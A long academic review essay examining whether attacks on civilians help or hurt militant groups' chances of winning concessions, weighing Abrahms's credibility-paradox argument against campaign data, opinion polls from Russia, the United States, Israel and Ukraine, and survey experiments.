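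Fortna has a different explanation for why terrorism fails. Attacking a market is easier than attacking a barracks, so in her view a group that attacks markets reveals its military weakness. In the terms of the worked example above, Abrahms thinks that an attack on civilians raises *p*, the target's estimate of the chance that the group is maximalist. Fortna's reasoning suggests that it may instead lower *c*, the losses the target expects from continued conflict. Either change makes refusal more attractive. But if Fortna is right, violence against civilians doesn't make the group's threat more believable, contrary to the half of the credibility paradox that Abrahms and his opponents both accept.

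In *Does Terrorism Pay?* (2016), Abrahms and Matthew Gottfried studied hostage crises instead of whole campaigns and found that governments were less likely to comply when the captors killed civilians. Hostage crises suit the question well in one respect, because the demand is usually specific and the government has to answer it within days or weeks. But many captors want only money or the release of prisoners, demands that Abrahms's 2006 study left out. A captor who kills a hostage also has one fewer to trade, and may have killed because the government had already refused. Either could explain the finding even if the government drew no conclusion about the captor's ultimate aims.

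Other researchers have studied why some rebels avoid attacking civilians. Hyeran Jo argues in *Compliant Rebels* (2015) that groups seeking recognition as legitimate are more likely to observe the laws of war, which forbid such attacks. Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, cite several studies arguing that rebels who depend on a local population are reluctant to use terrorism because they risk losing local support. If these rebels also do better in negotiations, their restraint may have reassured the government. But groups that have a large following and want international recognition have other negotiating advantages that don't depend on restraint.

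### Weak groups and losing groups

The most common objection to the campaign studies is that weakness leads groups both to attack civilians and to fail, so the choice of target makes no difference. Polo and Gleditsch (2016), in *Twisting Arms and Sending Messages*, note that rebels are typically weaker than the government they fight. Martha Crenshaw, another of the forum's reviewers, adds that it takes resources to assassinate an official or storm a guarded building. A small group might prefer such targets but be unable to reach them, then switch to them as it grows. Peter Krause made a similar objection in 2013, arguing that the dispute over whether terrorism works disappears once researchers account for how many members each group has.

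Abrahms (2013) replied to Krause that many studies had already done this. They had controlled for a group's membership, age, outside support and use of suicide attacks, and groups that used terrorism still did worse. He added that opinion polls and laboratory experiments supported the same conclusion, and a group's weakness can't easily explain how participants in an experiment respond to an attack.

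There is also some evidence against the first half of the objection, that weak groups are the ones that choose civilians. Crenshaw acknowledges that Fortna did not find that weakness matters. In Talibova and Wayne's data, the odds of hitting government targets were about a fifth lower for groups with thousands of members at their peak than for groups with only tens. The largest groups, with tens of thousands of members, showed no clear difference from those with tens.

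These replies deal with small groups better than with losing ones. A movement can have thousands of members and several foreign backers and still be running out of money or territory. If it starts bombing civilians at that point, the bombings will precede its defeat without causing it. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how each campaign was going just before the group changed its targets, which counts of members at a group's peak don't show.

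Abrahms replied more briefly in 2006 that anyone who blames the failures on the groups' weakness concedes that terrorists seldom force a change of policy. This is a fair answer to the claim that terrorism works, but it doesn't explain why terrorism fails.

A group may also attack civilians because its leaders have misjudged what works. James Wirtz, who introduced the forum, recounts Abrahms's example of Osama bin Laden, who expected attacks on civilians to drive the Americans out of the Middle East and cited the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan as evidence, although the Afghan fighters had won that war against an army. If many leaders make this mistake, their choice of targets depends partly on which victories they admire and less on their strength, and the comparison between campaigns would be fairer than the critics suppose.

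### Whether extreme groups choose civilian targets

The worked example above assumed that a maximalist group was four times as likely to kill civilians as a group with limited aims. If real groups differ in that way, the public's inference that a group that attacks civilians has extreme aims will often be correct.

Talibova and Wayne looked for such a pattern in 69,540 attacks by 600 organisations between 1970 and 2015, though they expected the opposite. They reasoned that a group with limited aims can hope to wear the public down until the government gives in, and that ordinary people in ordinary places are the best targets for that. A group that wants to overthrow the government cannot expect it to agree, so they thought such a group would do better to attack the state itself and provoke a harsh response that brings in recruits, until it is strong enough to take power by force.

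The data fit their reasoning. About 38 per cent of attacks by groups with limited aims hit civilian targets, compared with 27 per cent for maximalist groups. The difference persisted when they controlled for the group's size, age and ideology and for conditions in the country attacked. With these controls, the odds that an attack would hit a government target were about a third higher for a maximalist group.

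If those percentages are right, people who infer extreme aims from civilian victims are revising their estimates in the wrong direction. On these figures, someone who sees a 30 per cent chance that the group behind an attack is maximalist should lower that estimate to about 23 per cent on learning that the target was civilian, whereas in the worked example it rose to 63 per cent.

That would strongly support Abrahms's view that the inference is a mistake, but the study doesn't use his categories. Talibova and Wayne class secession as a maximalist aim, along with regime change, social revolution and empire. They count aims as limited only if a group wants autonomy, a change of policy or the preservation of the status quo. The Basque, Kurdish and Tamil campaigns for a separate state would therefore all be maximalist, and secessionist groups carried out more than a fifth of the attacks. Counting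 secession as a limited aim instead might widen the gap, close it or reverse it.

The sample also includes only organisations that had already taken up terrorism. The figures can show which targets such groups prefer, but not whether movements with limited aims are less likely to take up terrorism in the first place. If they are, the public can still treat a movement's turn to killing civilians as evidence that its aims are extreme. The percentages reflect a few very active groups more than the rest, since half of the organisations carried out five attacks or fewer and one carried out 5,314.

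People may respond to the number of victims as much as to who they were, and the data better support judging a group's aims by the number. With other factors held constant, attacks by maximalist groups killed or injured a little over one more person per attack than those by other groups. The average attack killed or injured about six. The authors attribute the difference to such groups' preference for bombs and other explosives.

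Crenshaw cites other research that gives ideology a larger role and finds that groups with exclusionary sectarian ideologies, such as jihadists, are prone to indiscriminate attacks, while rebels who want broad popular support choose their victims more carefully. Ideology and aims are different, as Talibova and Wayne insist, because a religious group may want only autonomy and a secular one may want a revolution. But a public that knows it is facing a jihadist group may have better reason to infer extreme aims from a massacre than one facing separatists.

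### Gains that go to a group's supporters

All the success rates above come from comparing what a group demanded with what it got. Abrahms defended this method in 2006 by arguing that terrorists generally have the same goals as the people they claim to represent, and differ only in believing that terrorism is the best way to achieve those goals. If so, a group that doesn't get what it demanded has also not achieved what those people want.

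Coe and colleagues disagree. They treat an armed group as a tool its supporters use to pressure a government, much as a government uses an army. In their model, the government, the supporters and the group each prefer a different policy. The supporters want some change, and the group wants much more. The government first chooses a policy, then the supporters decide how much money, shelter and other help to give the group, and the group decides whether to attack. In the basic version, the group will not fight without this help.

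The group's supporters can move the government towards the policy they want by threatening to back the group for a while if the government refuses. This works only if the attacks hurt the government enough and the supporters can withstand the strain of helping the group and the government's reprisals. The government then makes a modest concession, the supporters withdraw their help, and the group loses the means to fight. A researcher who compared this outcome with the group's manifesto would record a failure, even though the supporters had gained a concession.

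This would let a government make a concession even if it were certain that the attackers wanted to destroy it, because it would be relying on their supporters to stop backing attacks rather than on the group's assurance. In the model, moderate supporters even have a reason to prefer an extreme group. Such a group will fight for less support because it has more to gain from victory, and the government fears its victory more. A reputation for extreme aims can therefore make concessions more likely, contrary to Abrahms's argument that it makes them less likely.

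The model is tested on Hamas between 1993 and 2006, and on the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland. Hamas wanted to replace Israel with an Islamist state. In a 2003 poll, during the second intifada, 76 per cent of Palestinians preferred two states or a single state agreed by both sides, and only 21 per cent wanted Palestinian rule over both peoples. Israel made concessions closer to what the majority wanted during the peace process of the 1990s and again when it withdrew from Gaza in 2005. During the peace process, Palestinian support for attacks on Israeli civilians averaged 29 per cent, and an average of 43 Israelis died each year. During the second intifada, average support was 53 per cent and an average of 190 Israelis died each year. In 2005, average support was 41 per cent and 51 Israelis died.

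These numbers fit the theory, but three periods in one conflict can't show what caused what. Support for violence may fall when people hope for peace, whatever the reason for their hope, and a government may find it easier to make concessions when fewer of its citizens are dying. The theory also relies on a strong assumption that supporters can stop the violence. Coe and colleagues acknowledge that some groups fund themselves through crime or savings, and that Hamas and the IRA both carried out unpopular attacks to spoil peace agreements.

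Researchers can also count gains as concessions when they are too small to qualify. When Pape credited Palestinian groups with Israel's partial withdrawals of 1994, Abrahms objected that the number of Israeli settlers had grown by 167 per cent over the same period. The same objection applies to treating the peace process as a gain for Hamas's supporters. The model also doesn't show whether killing civilians helped, because it deals with attacks on a government in general. A campaign against soldiers might have won the same or larger concessions.

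Cronin complains that both sides in the debate have left it unclear what "effective" means and whom each attack was meant to influence. She notes that several movements that followed Mao Zedong's rules for revolutionary war, including the North Vietnamese and the Khmer Rouge, killed thousands of civilians on the other side. Some of these movements took power, mostly by what Schelling called brute force, so they are not counterexamples to a claim about concessions. But they do show that killing civilians does not always prevent a movement from winning a war.

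### What the campaign record leaves out

Taken together, the studies give strong reason to doubt that attacking civilians is a good way to win concessions. They differ on how much of the failure comes from the attacks themselves, although the comparisons in Abrahms (2012) and Fortna suggest that some of it does. None of the campaign data measures what the target thought the group wanted, so these studies cannot test whether targets infer extreme aims from attacks on civilians.

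ETA is one of the three groups in the top row of the table, so the 2006 result depends partly on it. It killed civilians and did not get a Basque state. The Spanish may have come to believe that ETA wanted to destroy Spain, or they may have believed ETA's stated aim and decided that the Basque Country was too much to give up.

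## What publics thought their attackers wanted

Opinion polls can help tell these two reactions apart. If Abrahms is right, then after an attack on civilians more people should say that the attackers want to destroy their country, and those people should be the ones who oppose concessions. Pollsters have seldom asked about the attackers' aims and about concessions in the same survey. They have also seldom asked, before a group attacked, what people thought it wanted, so a belief recorded afterwards may be older than the attack. And a poll taken weeks later also reflects what happened in those weeks, including what politicians said. In 2006 Abrahms drew on polls from Russia, the United States and Israel, and each case has at least one of these problems.

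### Russia after the apartment bombings

During the first Chechen war, Russians preferred an independent Chechnya to continued fighting by two to one. President Boris Yeltsin's approval rating rose from 21 to 52 per cent in three months of 1996, as he turned towards negotiations. Acceptance of Chechen independence went on growing after the war. Pain (2000), in *The Second Chechen War*, cites a 1998 survey in which 82 per cent of Russians were either happy for Chechnya to leave or willing to accept it. (Emil Pain had advised the Russian government on ethnic relations.)

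After the bombings of September 1999 the ratio reversed, and Russians preferred war by two to one, even when pollsters warned them of heavy losses. Only 15 per cent thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. In a poll a year after the bombings, almost twice as many Russians named a motive such as killing Russians or bringing Russia to its knees as named independence.

Abrahms has no matching poll on Chechen motives from before the bombings. For that period he relies on scholars of Russia, who judged that the public had seen the Chechens as fighting for national liberation. The Public Opinion Foundation, which ran the later poll, reported in 2002 that people mentioned independence less often than they used to. But it described the motive as "gradually dying out", which seems unlike a sudden reaction to the three bombings. The Foundation got most of its money from the presidential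 administration, according to the Wilson Center's *A Pollster's Perspective on the Putin Phenomenon*, although it chose its own topics.

Other events may also have hardened Russian opinion. Pain thinks Russian sympathy for the Chechens had been declining since 1996, as armed bands raided neighbouring regions and kidnapped journalists and aid workers. In August 1999, weeks before the Moscow bombings, the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev led about 2,000 fighters into the neighbouring republic of Dagestan and tried to seize parts of it. This gave Russians a reason to think that some Chechen leaders wanted more than Chechnya. Pain also thinks NATO's bombing of Serbia that spring persuaded many Russians that they could justify using similar force.

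Pain also gives the authorities much of the credit. They had concluded that they lost the first war partly because they had failed to present the Chechen fighters as criminals and terrorists. In the second war they restricted reporters' access and kept criticism off the main television channels. They also kept changing the war's purpose, from repelling the raid on Dagestan, to creating a protective zone, to destroying the terrorists and finally to preserving Russia's territory, and most of the public did not object. O'Loughlin, Ó Tuathail and Kolossov (2004) found in *Russian geopolitical storylines and public opinion in the wake of 9–11* that, after September 2001, Vladimir Putin's administration consistently equated the war with the American campaign against al-Qaida.

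Polls from December 1999 suggest that Russians' views on the war depended heavily on their leaders. Lambroschini (1999), in *Russia*, reported that 38 per cent supported the war "whatever the price", but 45 per cent thought they would support peace talks if Putin or Yeltsin proposed them. The second group had not concluded that negotiation was pointless. In another poll from that autumn, 60 per cent said they felt hatred and a longing for revenge. Anger could therefore explain much of the hardening in Russian opinion, whatever Russians thought the Chechens wanted.

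Some people suspect that the Russian security service, the FSB, planted the bombs itself. Much of the suspicion comes from an incident in Ryazan, where police found what looked like a bomb under an apartment building on 22 September 1999. Two days later the FSB's director said it was a dummy from a training exercise. A film discussed in the Wilson Center's *Foiled Attack or Failed Exercise* pointed out discrepancies in his explanation but did not prove that the FSB had plotted the bombings. *The Invalidity of the 1999 Russia Bombings Conspiracy Theory* rejects the idea altogether.

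Abrahms's argument depends only on whom Russians blamed, and he notes that fewer than 10 per cent accepted the theory that the FSB was responsible. The public was less certain than this implies. In 2002 polls that Levinson describes in *Who Needs It*, 6 per cent blamed the secret services, another 37 per cent would not rule out their involvement, and 38 per cent did rule it out. In both 2007 and 2015, only about a quarter of the Russians polled for the Levada Center's *Beslan school tragedy* (2015) had a clear or fairly clear idea of who was responsible. These doubts may have grown after 2000, when Pain wrote that the public was more convinced than ever of Chechen guilt.

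The hardening did not last. Six months after the bombings, 73 per cent of Russians wanted federal forces to advance and 19 per cent wanted negotiations. From January 2000, the polling centre VTsIOM repeatedly asked whether Russia should continue the military operation or begin talks with the Chechen leadership:

| Date | Continue the operation | Begin talks |
|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | 36% | 53% |
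| Around September 2001 | 41% | 44% |
| May 2002 | 31% | 62% |
| September 2002 | 34% | 57% |
| 25–28 October 2002 (Moscow theatre siege) | 46% | 45% |
| December 2002 | 36% | 56% |
| November–December 2003 | 20% | 67% |

The 2001 and 2002 figures appeared in the Jamestown Foundation's *Polls Show Support for Chechen Operation on Increase* (2001), *Russians Say Talk, Not More War* (2002), *Poll*, *Survey Results, Again* and *Russian Opinion Turns Away from War*. The last row comes from Caucasian Knot's *Most Russians believe Chechen war is still going on* (2003).

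The theatre siege gives better evidence of hardening than the 1999 bombings do, because VTsIOM asked the same question shortly before the attack, around the time of it and soon afterwards. When gunmen took a Moscow audience hostage, support for talks fell by 12 points and support for the war rose by 12. By December both had almost returned to their September levels. The question did not cover the attackers' aims, so the shift could reflect fear, anger or Abrahms's inference. The siege may also have contributed to the distrust of a land-for-peace deal that Abrahms attributes to the 1999 bombings, because the Public Opinion Foundation poll that found this distrust took place in November 2002, a month after the siege.

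Some Russians wanted to negotiate despite having a low opinion of the enemy. In October 2003, the Jamestown Foundation's *Poll Highlights Hostility Toward Chechens* reported that 67 per cent of Russians were convinced that Chechens understood only force and saw weakness in attempts to talk to them as equals. In another poll a few weeks later, 67 per cent wanted talks. If both samples represented the country, at least a third of Russians must have held both views.

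The army's losses seem to have mattered more. In September and October 2001, Gerber and Mendelson (2002), in *How Russians Think about Chechnya*, asked 2,405 Russians which feelings reports from the war provoked in them, and let them choose two. Sixty-eight per cent chose alarm at Russian troop losses, while 15 per cent chose anger at the Chechens. Those who felt this alarm had 59 per cent higher odds of favouring a ceasefire, after controlling for other views and for age, sex, education and region. This fits Abrahms's claim that attacks on soldiers lead a public to reconsider its policy. But people who saw the war mainly as a matter of national security, including the struggle against terrorism, were less likely to want a ceasefire, and the government had worked hard to make people see it that way.

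### The United States after September 11

Al-Qaida had been publishing its demands since at least 1998. It wanted American forces to leave the Persian Gulf and the United States to stop supporting Israel, Muslim rulers such as the Saudi royal family, and wars that killed Muslims. Few Americans connected the attacks with these demands. In one poll from September 2001, 15 per cent agreed that American foreign policies were "partly the reason" for al-Qaida's terrorism. In another poll that month, more people thought the attacks were aimed at America's democracy, freedom, values or way of life than at its interference in the Muslim world.

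Abrahms also cites a poll in which only one in five respondents agreed that the United States had been unfair to other countries in ways that might have motivated the attacks. That question is harder to interpret because it asks about fairness and motive at once. Someone who thought al-Qaida was reacting to American policy, but considered the policy fair, would have had to disagree.

These polls came within two weeks of the attacks, and Abrahms has no earlier ones to compare them with. Most Americans had probably heard little about al-Qaida's demands by then, since Abrahms says the major Western media began to publish excerpts from its statements regularly only in 2004. They had heard a lot from President George W. Bush, who said the terrorists' true nature was visible "in the nature of their attacks" and explained their motives by listing what the country was suffering. When people were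 afraid to fly, he said the terrorists wanted to stop them flying, and when the economy shrank, he said they wanted the economy to stop.

Bush's reaction to the anthrax attacks of October 2001 in some ways illustrates the theory better. When a reporter asked whether they were directly connected to September 11, he said that he had no direct evidence but saw some links, and that both sets of attacks were "motivated to disrupt Americans' way of life". With no known attacker or record of demands, he had little but the attacks' effects to infer the motive from. Still, a president rallying a frightened country has other reasons to describe an enemy this way, and we can't tell from his speeches what he privately believed.

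It is also not clear that Americans were badly wrong. Bin Laden denied that he wanted to change American values, and Abrahms finds few references to them in al-Qaida's statements. But bin Laden told Americans to give up their "spiritless materialistic life" and warned that freedom and human rights in their country were doomed. The movement may have wanted more than it publicly demanded, and Abrahms takes no position on whether its followers would have stopped fighting if the United States had met its demands.

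None of these polls asked Americans what they would concede. Abrahms cites government policy as evidence that they hardened. Washington increased its troops in the Persian Gulf fifteenfold and drew closer to the rulers whom al-Qaida wanted it to abandon. A country could do this because it thinks its enemy can't be appeased, but also because it is powerful, angry and determined to keep its position in the region. The American case is therefore evidence about the motives people attribute to an attacker, but it can't show that those beliefs caused the refusal to concede.

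### Israel during the first intifada

The first intifada, a Palestinian uprising in the West Bank and Gaza that began in December 1987, was much less deadly, killing 20 Israeli civilians in about three years. During the uprising, the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) recognised Israel within its pre-1967 borders and renounced terrorism. Abrahms cites an estimate by Gene Sharp, a scholar of nonviolent resistance, that only 15 per cent of the demonstrations were violent. Yet 80 per cent of Israelis thought the Palestinians' methods were mainly violent, and 93 per cent thought the uprising was directed at civilians as well as the army.

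In December 1990 the Guttman Institute, an Israeli research centre, asked people what the uprising was for. Eighty-five per cent said its purpose was to cause damage and injury, and 15 per cent said it was to express protest. Two thirds thought it was aimed at Israel's existence, and the other third at freeing the West Bank and Gaza.

The political scientist Edy Kaufman then compared individual people's answers. Those who saw Palestinian tactics as mainly violent were more likely to say that the Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel, while those who saw more nonviolence were more likely to say that the Palestinians wanted to liberate the territories. The pattern held whichever party people supported, which Abrahms takes as a sign that it did not come from their existing political attitudes.

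Of the polls in the three cases, Kaufman's comes closest to testing the second step of the argument, because it links beliefs about violence to beliefs about aims in the same people. But beliefs about aims could also shape beliefs about violence. Someone who already believes that Palestinians want to destroy Israel may see a thrown stone as an attempted killing, while someone who believes they want a state may see it as a protest. Party is only a rough measure of such beliefs, since two Labour voters could differ widely in how much they feared the Palestinians. Jervis's work on images suggests that each belief has some influence on the other.

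Israelis also judged the violence more accurately than the 15 per cent figure suggests. Pressman (2015), in *Throwing Stones in Social Science*, points out that Sharp gave no source for that figure. Estimates of how violent the uprising was depend mostly on how one classifies stone-throwing. Israeli army records list nearly 66,000 "general disturbances" in 1990, a category that mixes stone-throwing with barricades, burning tyres and demonstrations, but never more than 344 shootings in a year. Scholars who count only the shootings as violence can call the uprising 97 per cent nonviolent. But Pressman found newspaper reports of 535 Israelis injured by stones between 1989 and 1992, about half of them not members of the security forces. In Kaufman's own sample of Israeli press coverage, 60 per cent of reported events were violent.

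So Israelis may have judged the methods fairly well and still misjudged the aims. The polls on concessions are a bigger problem for Abrahms. Pressman reports that between April 1987 and March 1989, the share of Israelis willing to give up part of the territories in return for adequate guarantees rose from 41 to 54 per cent. Support for talks with the PLO rose from 42 to 58 per cent. Abrahms cites an August 1988 report that the uprising had weakened Israelis' belief in peace, but if it had, many of them still became more willing to compromise. Opinion may have hardened again before the Guttman poll, which came 21 months after the last of these figures.

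In 1993 Israel signed the Oslo Accords and accepted the principle of trading land for peace, even though many Israelis believed that the Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel. Pressman thinks the uprising helped bring this about by showing Israelis that the occupation had drawbacks for them, and that the 1991 Gulf War and the end of the Cold War also contributed. Abrahms credits American pressure and strategists' worries about ruling a growing Palestinian population.

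The intifada is an odd case for Abrahms to choose, because its participants mostly threw stones, often at soldiers, and killed few civilians. On his own theory, such restraint should have hurt the chances of a concession less than a bombing campaign would, and the rise in support for compromise is consistent with that. The later Israeli polls he cites are more relevant to terrorism. Throughout the 1990s, when asked about Palestinian aspirations, respondents most often said that the Palestinians wanted to conquer Israel and destroy much of its Jewish population. This view peaked when attacks were frequent. Regular polls from 1994 onward also found that Israelis were less likely after attacks to regard the Palestinians as partners for peace or to support the peace process.

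Pollsters repeated these questions, so the results show that opinion changed as the violence did. Israelis who inferred from Hamas's bombings that it wanted to replace their state were right about Hamas. Their mistake, if they made one, was to attribute the same aim to Palestinians in general.

### Ukraine since the Russian invasion

The polling record is longer in Ukraine, where the attacker is a state. Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has polled Ukrainians many times about Russia's aims and about giving up territory.

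Most Ukrainians think that Russia wants to destroy their nation or kill most of its people. The share was 60 per cent in mid-2024, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Majority of Ukrainians think Russia's goal in war is extermination* (2024), 66 per cent in early 2025, according to Espreso's *Two-thirds of Ukrainians say Russia's goal is genocide, Ukraine's destruction* (2025), and 69 per cent in January 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Almost 70% of Ukrainians say Russia's goal is to destroy Ukrainian nation* (2026). In January 2026, only 2 per cent thought that Russia would be satisfied with the eastern region of Donbas, roughly the settlement then under negotiation. The pollsters, quoted in ZMINA's *Most Ukrainians see Russia's war as an attempt at genocide*, said that belief in Russia's destructive aims "significantly narrows the range of solutions" that Ukrainians could accept, which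 fits Abrahms's argument.

Ukrainians' refusal to give up territory weakened as the war went on but did not disappear. In a May 2022 survey reported by the University of Colorado Boulder (2022), 82 per cent agreed that Ukraine should give up no territory under any circumstances, even if this prolonged the war and threatened the country's independence. KIIS, which words its regular question differently, found that until May 2023 only 8 to 10 per cent of respondents were willing to accept territorial losses, but by May 2024 32 per cent were (Bukvy, *1 in 3 Ukrainians say they can accept territorial concessions*). That share reached 39 per cent in February 2025 (Ukrinform, *Over half of Ukrainians stand firm against any territorial concessions*) and was back to 33 per cent in December 2025, when 53 per cent opposed any concession (Pohorilov 2026, *Most Ukrainians reject territorial concessions,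 39% back freezing the front line*).

Beliefs about Russia's aims can't explain these changes. Between mid-2024 and January 2026, the share who thought Russia intended to destroy Ukraine rose by nine percentage points, while the share willing to accept losses rose and then fell back to about where it started. The earlier rise in willingness, from a tenth of the population to a third, more likely reflects the war's growing toll. In the worked example, *c* can grow until some people would concede even to an enemy they believe to be maximalist.

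The answers also depend on what Ukraine would get in return:

| Proposal | Date of poll | Would accept | Would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over territory that Ukraine still controls | Late 2025 | 18% | 66% |
| Formally recognise some territory as Russian | Late 2025 | 25% | 58% |
| Freeze the front line without recognising anything | Late 2025 | 39% | 50% |
| Give up all of Donbas for security guarantees | January 2026 | 40% | 52% |
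| A deal with concessions, EU membership by 2027, security guarantees and reconstruction | March 2026 | 61% | – |

The first three rows come from RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions to Russia*, the fourth from Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians against giving up territories for security guarantees* (2026), and the last from bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (2026). The 40 per cent of respondents who would give up Donbas include 31 per cent who called it a difficult compromise and only 9 per cent who would agree easily.

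Giving up Donbas would mean handing over land that Ukraine still held. About twice as many Ukrainians would accept this in exchange for guarantees as would hand over such land when the question mentioned nothing in return. The two questions describe different territory, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the resistance is a commitment problem. Ukrainians do not trust Russia's assurances, and more of them will consider a deal if someone else guarantees it. Even so, in January 2026, 57 per cent expected Russia to attack again after a ceasefire backed by American and European guarantees, and 11 per cent did not, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Poll shows 69% of Ukrainians sceptical about success of peace talks* (2026).

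Some of the support for the March package may also have come from exhaustion. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* reports that in January 2026 nearly two thirds of Ukrainians were ready to endure the war for as long as necessary. The figure was 48 per cent in April and 61 per cent in late July and early August, according to Aris (2026), *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*. The March poll therefore came at a low point in that willingness, and the same package might have had less support in the summer.

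All these percentages leave out many people. KIIS can't survey the occupied regions, and Russia Matters notes that many of those who doubted Ukraine's ability to resist have left the country. Both gaps probably make the population look more united than it was before the war.

The Ukrainian polls are better evidence about the third step of Abrahms's argument than about the second. They show that a public can go on believing the worst of its enemy for years while a large minority, and for some packages a majority, comes to favour concessions. They can't show that civilian deaths produced the belief, because an army that invades a whole country and annexes parts of it gives people plenty of other evidence about its aims. Ukrainians may also be right about those aims. To isolate the effect of the deaths, researchers would have to keep the attacker and its demands the same and change only the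 victims, which no pollster can do in a real war.

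## Experiments on how people judge an attacker's aims

An experimenter can test how violence affects people's judgments of an attacker's aims by giving them versions of a story that differ only in what the attackers do to their victims. In *The Credibility Paradox*, whose abstract Schneier reprinted, Abrahms did this with a national sample of adults. Everyone read about a group that had taken American hostages and promised to lay down its weapons if some of its members were freed from prison. In one version the group left the hostages unharmed, and in the other it killed them.

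According to Young, people who read about the killings were 20 per cent more likely to give the group's preferences the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale. They were also 23 per cent more likely to think the group would not disarm even if it got its prisoners back. Young does not give the underlying shares, so these figures could be percentage points or proportional increases.

The experiment rules out several explanations that the campaign records and the polls leave open. Groups that kill civilians may want more than groups that don't, but both versions of the group in the story want the same thing. The public may never hear real attackers' demands, but every respondent read this group's demand. In Kaufman's Israeli poll, people's beliefs about Palestinian aims may have influenced their view of Palestinian methods, whereas here the story specified the methods.

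Abrahms also asked people how extreme the group's aims were and whether it would keep its word, two judgements that his theory tends to treat as one. The killings made people more pessimistic about both, but we can't tell whether the first judgement led to the second. The result also can't settle whether the inference is a bias, because the group is fictional and there is no fact about whether it would have disarmed.

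Young objected that this was a single experiment on Americans, who may have been thinking of September 11 when they answered. He also pointed out that many real groups do have extreme aims. This doesn't undermine the result, but it may explain the respondents' beliefs. Someone who has heard about al-Qaida for a decade may assume that an unnamed group of killers resembles it.

Young's exception is the Army of God, an American anti-abortion group. He links it to the bombing of the Atlanta Olympics and the murder of an abortion provider in Florida, but about one in five Americans shared its aim of ending legal abortion. A story about a group with such a familiar and fairly common aim would be a harder test of Abrahms's theory.

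### From extreme aims to refusing a deal

The hostage experiment tests the second step of Abrahms's argument, in which people infer aims from violence. In *Angry at the Unjust, Scared of the Powerful*, Giner-Sorolla and Maitner (2013) tested something close to the third step by telling people what a type of group wanted and asking whether the United States should deal with it.

The main sample was 1,072 Americans, chosen to represent the population. Some read about violent groups that had little interest in America and harmed Americans only as a side effect. Others read about groups that wanted revenge because they believed American companies and governments had exploited their country. The rest read about groups that were driven by hatred and thought America should be "eliminated from the face of the earth". The researchers also varied the groups' power, describing them to some respondents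 as small, with almost no money or weapons, and to others as large, with nearly limitless access to both.

As Abrahms would expect, people were most willing to negotiate with the groups that had little interest in America, less willing if the groups wanted revenge, and least willing if they hated America and wanted it eliminated. The difference between the last two was only just statistically significant, but anger probably doesn't explain it, because people were about equally angry at both kinds of group and about equally keen to attack them.

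The results of further analysis were less clear. When the researchers considered people's emotions together with their judgements of the group, anger had no separate relationship with willingness to negotiate. People were less willing if they thought that the group meant harm, that nobody had provoked it or that it was acting unjustly. But in another analysis, which left these judgements out, anger accounted for part of the reluctance. Thinking that a group is unjust also makes people angry, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

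The effect of aims was also small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's willingness to negotiate. A group's power had an effect of similar size in the other direction, with people more willing to negotiate with powerful groups. That fits the worked example, in which a rise in *c*, the cost of continued conflict, makes conceding more attractive. (People were also more willing to attack powerful groups.)

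Giner-Sorolla and Maitner counted support for trying to talk a group out of harming America as willingness to negotiate, but talking is a much smaller step than conceding something. They also presented the groups' aims to respondents as established fact. Their experiment and Abrahms's together give some support to each of the two steps, but neither experiment tested the full sequence, from an act of violence to a belief about aims to a refusal to concede, in the same people.

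### Anger and the wish to punish

Giner-Sorolla and Maitner described groups that posed a threat. People who have just heard about an actual attack have more reason to be angry, and their anger may matter more. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) reports psychological research in which, after a foreign attack, anger moved people towards militaristic and conservative attitudes more than fear did.

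Wayne (2023), in *Terrified or Enraged?*, tested the effects of anger in an experiment with 5,499 American adults. Most of them read a made-up news report of an attack, said to have happened the day before, that killed at least two Americans and wounded dozens. They believed the report was real until Wayne told them afterwards. Among those who only read the report and answered questions, 62 per cent felt more anger than fear, and 18 per cent felt more fear than anger.

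Wayne asked other respondents to write about aspects of terrorism that had made them angry, or about aspects that had frightened them. Both exercises raised support for retaliation, though the evidence was weaker for the anger exercise. The angry respondents gave more weight to punishing the attackers, while the frightened ones gave more weight to stopping them from attacking again.

She had also expected anger to make people less willing to conciliate terrorists, but it did not change support for conciliation. This counts against the idea that anger is what hardens the public. It also fits poorly with Abrahms's argument, because reading about a deadly attack did not significantly reduce support for conciliation either. Perhaps so few Americans favoured conciliation to begin with that support had little room to fall, or perhaps one more attack did little to change what they already believed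 about terrorists.

Wayne also compared attacks on civilians at a mall with attacks on troops at a base. The mall attack provoked slightly less support for retaliation, although the difference was only marginally significant. If the killing of civilians is what makes a public hostile, the mall attack should have provoked more. Abrahms's wider argument depends on this comparison, which the hostage experiment did not include.

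Wayne's result doesn't refute Abrahms, because she asked about emotions and policies, and people may want to retaliate equally against two attackers whose aims they judge differently. The attackers in her reports were jihadists or white nationalists, whose aims most readers probably thought they already knew. The base she described was in the United States, whereas Abrahms is mainly thinking of troops whom a government could bring home.

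The attackers' identity mattered more than the victims'. Republicans were angrier and more retaliatory than Democrats after a jihadist attack, and less so after a white nationalist one. When Wayne first made everyone angry, this gap shrank by about half. Reactions to the same act therefore depended on what people already thought of the attacker, much as Jervis's work on images would suggest.

### Concessions that work and are still unpopular

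If people refuse to concede because they expect the attackers to break their word, they should approve more of a concession that ends the violence. Gottfried (2013), in *The Domestic Politics of Coercive Terrorism*, tested this with 1,000 Lebanese and 2,794 American adults. They read that a car bomb had killed ten people in their country and that the group responsible threatened more attacks unless the government freed one of the group's leaders. Gottfried varied whether the government agreed, whether the group carried out nine more attacks that brought the death toll to 100 within a year, and whether the political opposition praised or criticised the government. Participants then said whether they approved of how the prime minister or president had handled the crisis.

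| What happened in the story | Approval in Lebanon | Approval in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Government refused, no more attacks | 78.5% | 82.1% |
| Government refused, nine more attacks | 64.3% | 68.8% |
| Government conceded, no more attacks | 33.3% | 33.8% |
| Government conceded, nine more attacks | 13.5% | 20.9% |

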